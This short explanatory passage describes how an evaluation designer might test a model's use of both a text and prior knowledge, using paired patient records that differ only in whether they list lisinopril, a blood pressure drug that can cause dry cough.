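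Many practical questions require both the text and prior knowledge. A doctor might ask whether any medicine in a patient's record could explain a dry cough. The model has to get the medicines from the record and their side effects from medical knowledge. To test this, a designer could write two versions of a record that differ only in one medicine. One would list lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine that can cause a dry cough, and the other would list a medicine that doesn't. The medical facts would stay real, but the correct answer would change with the record.
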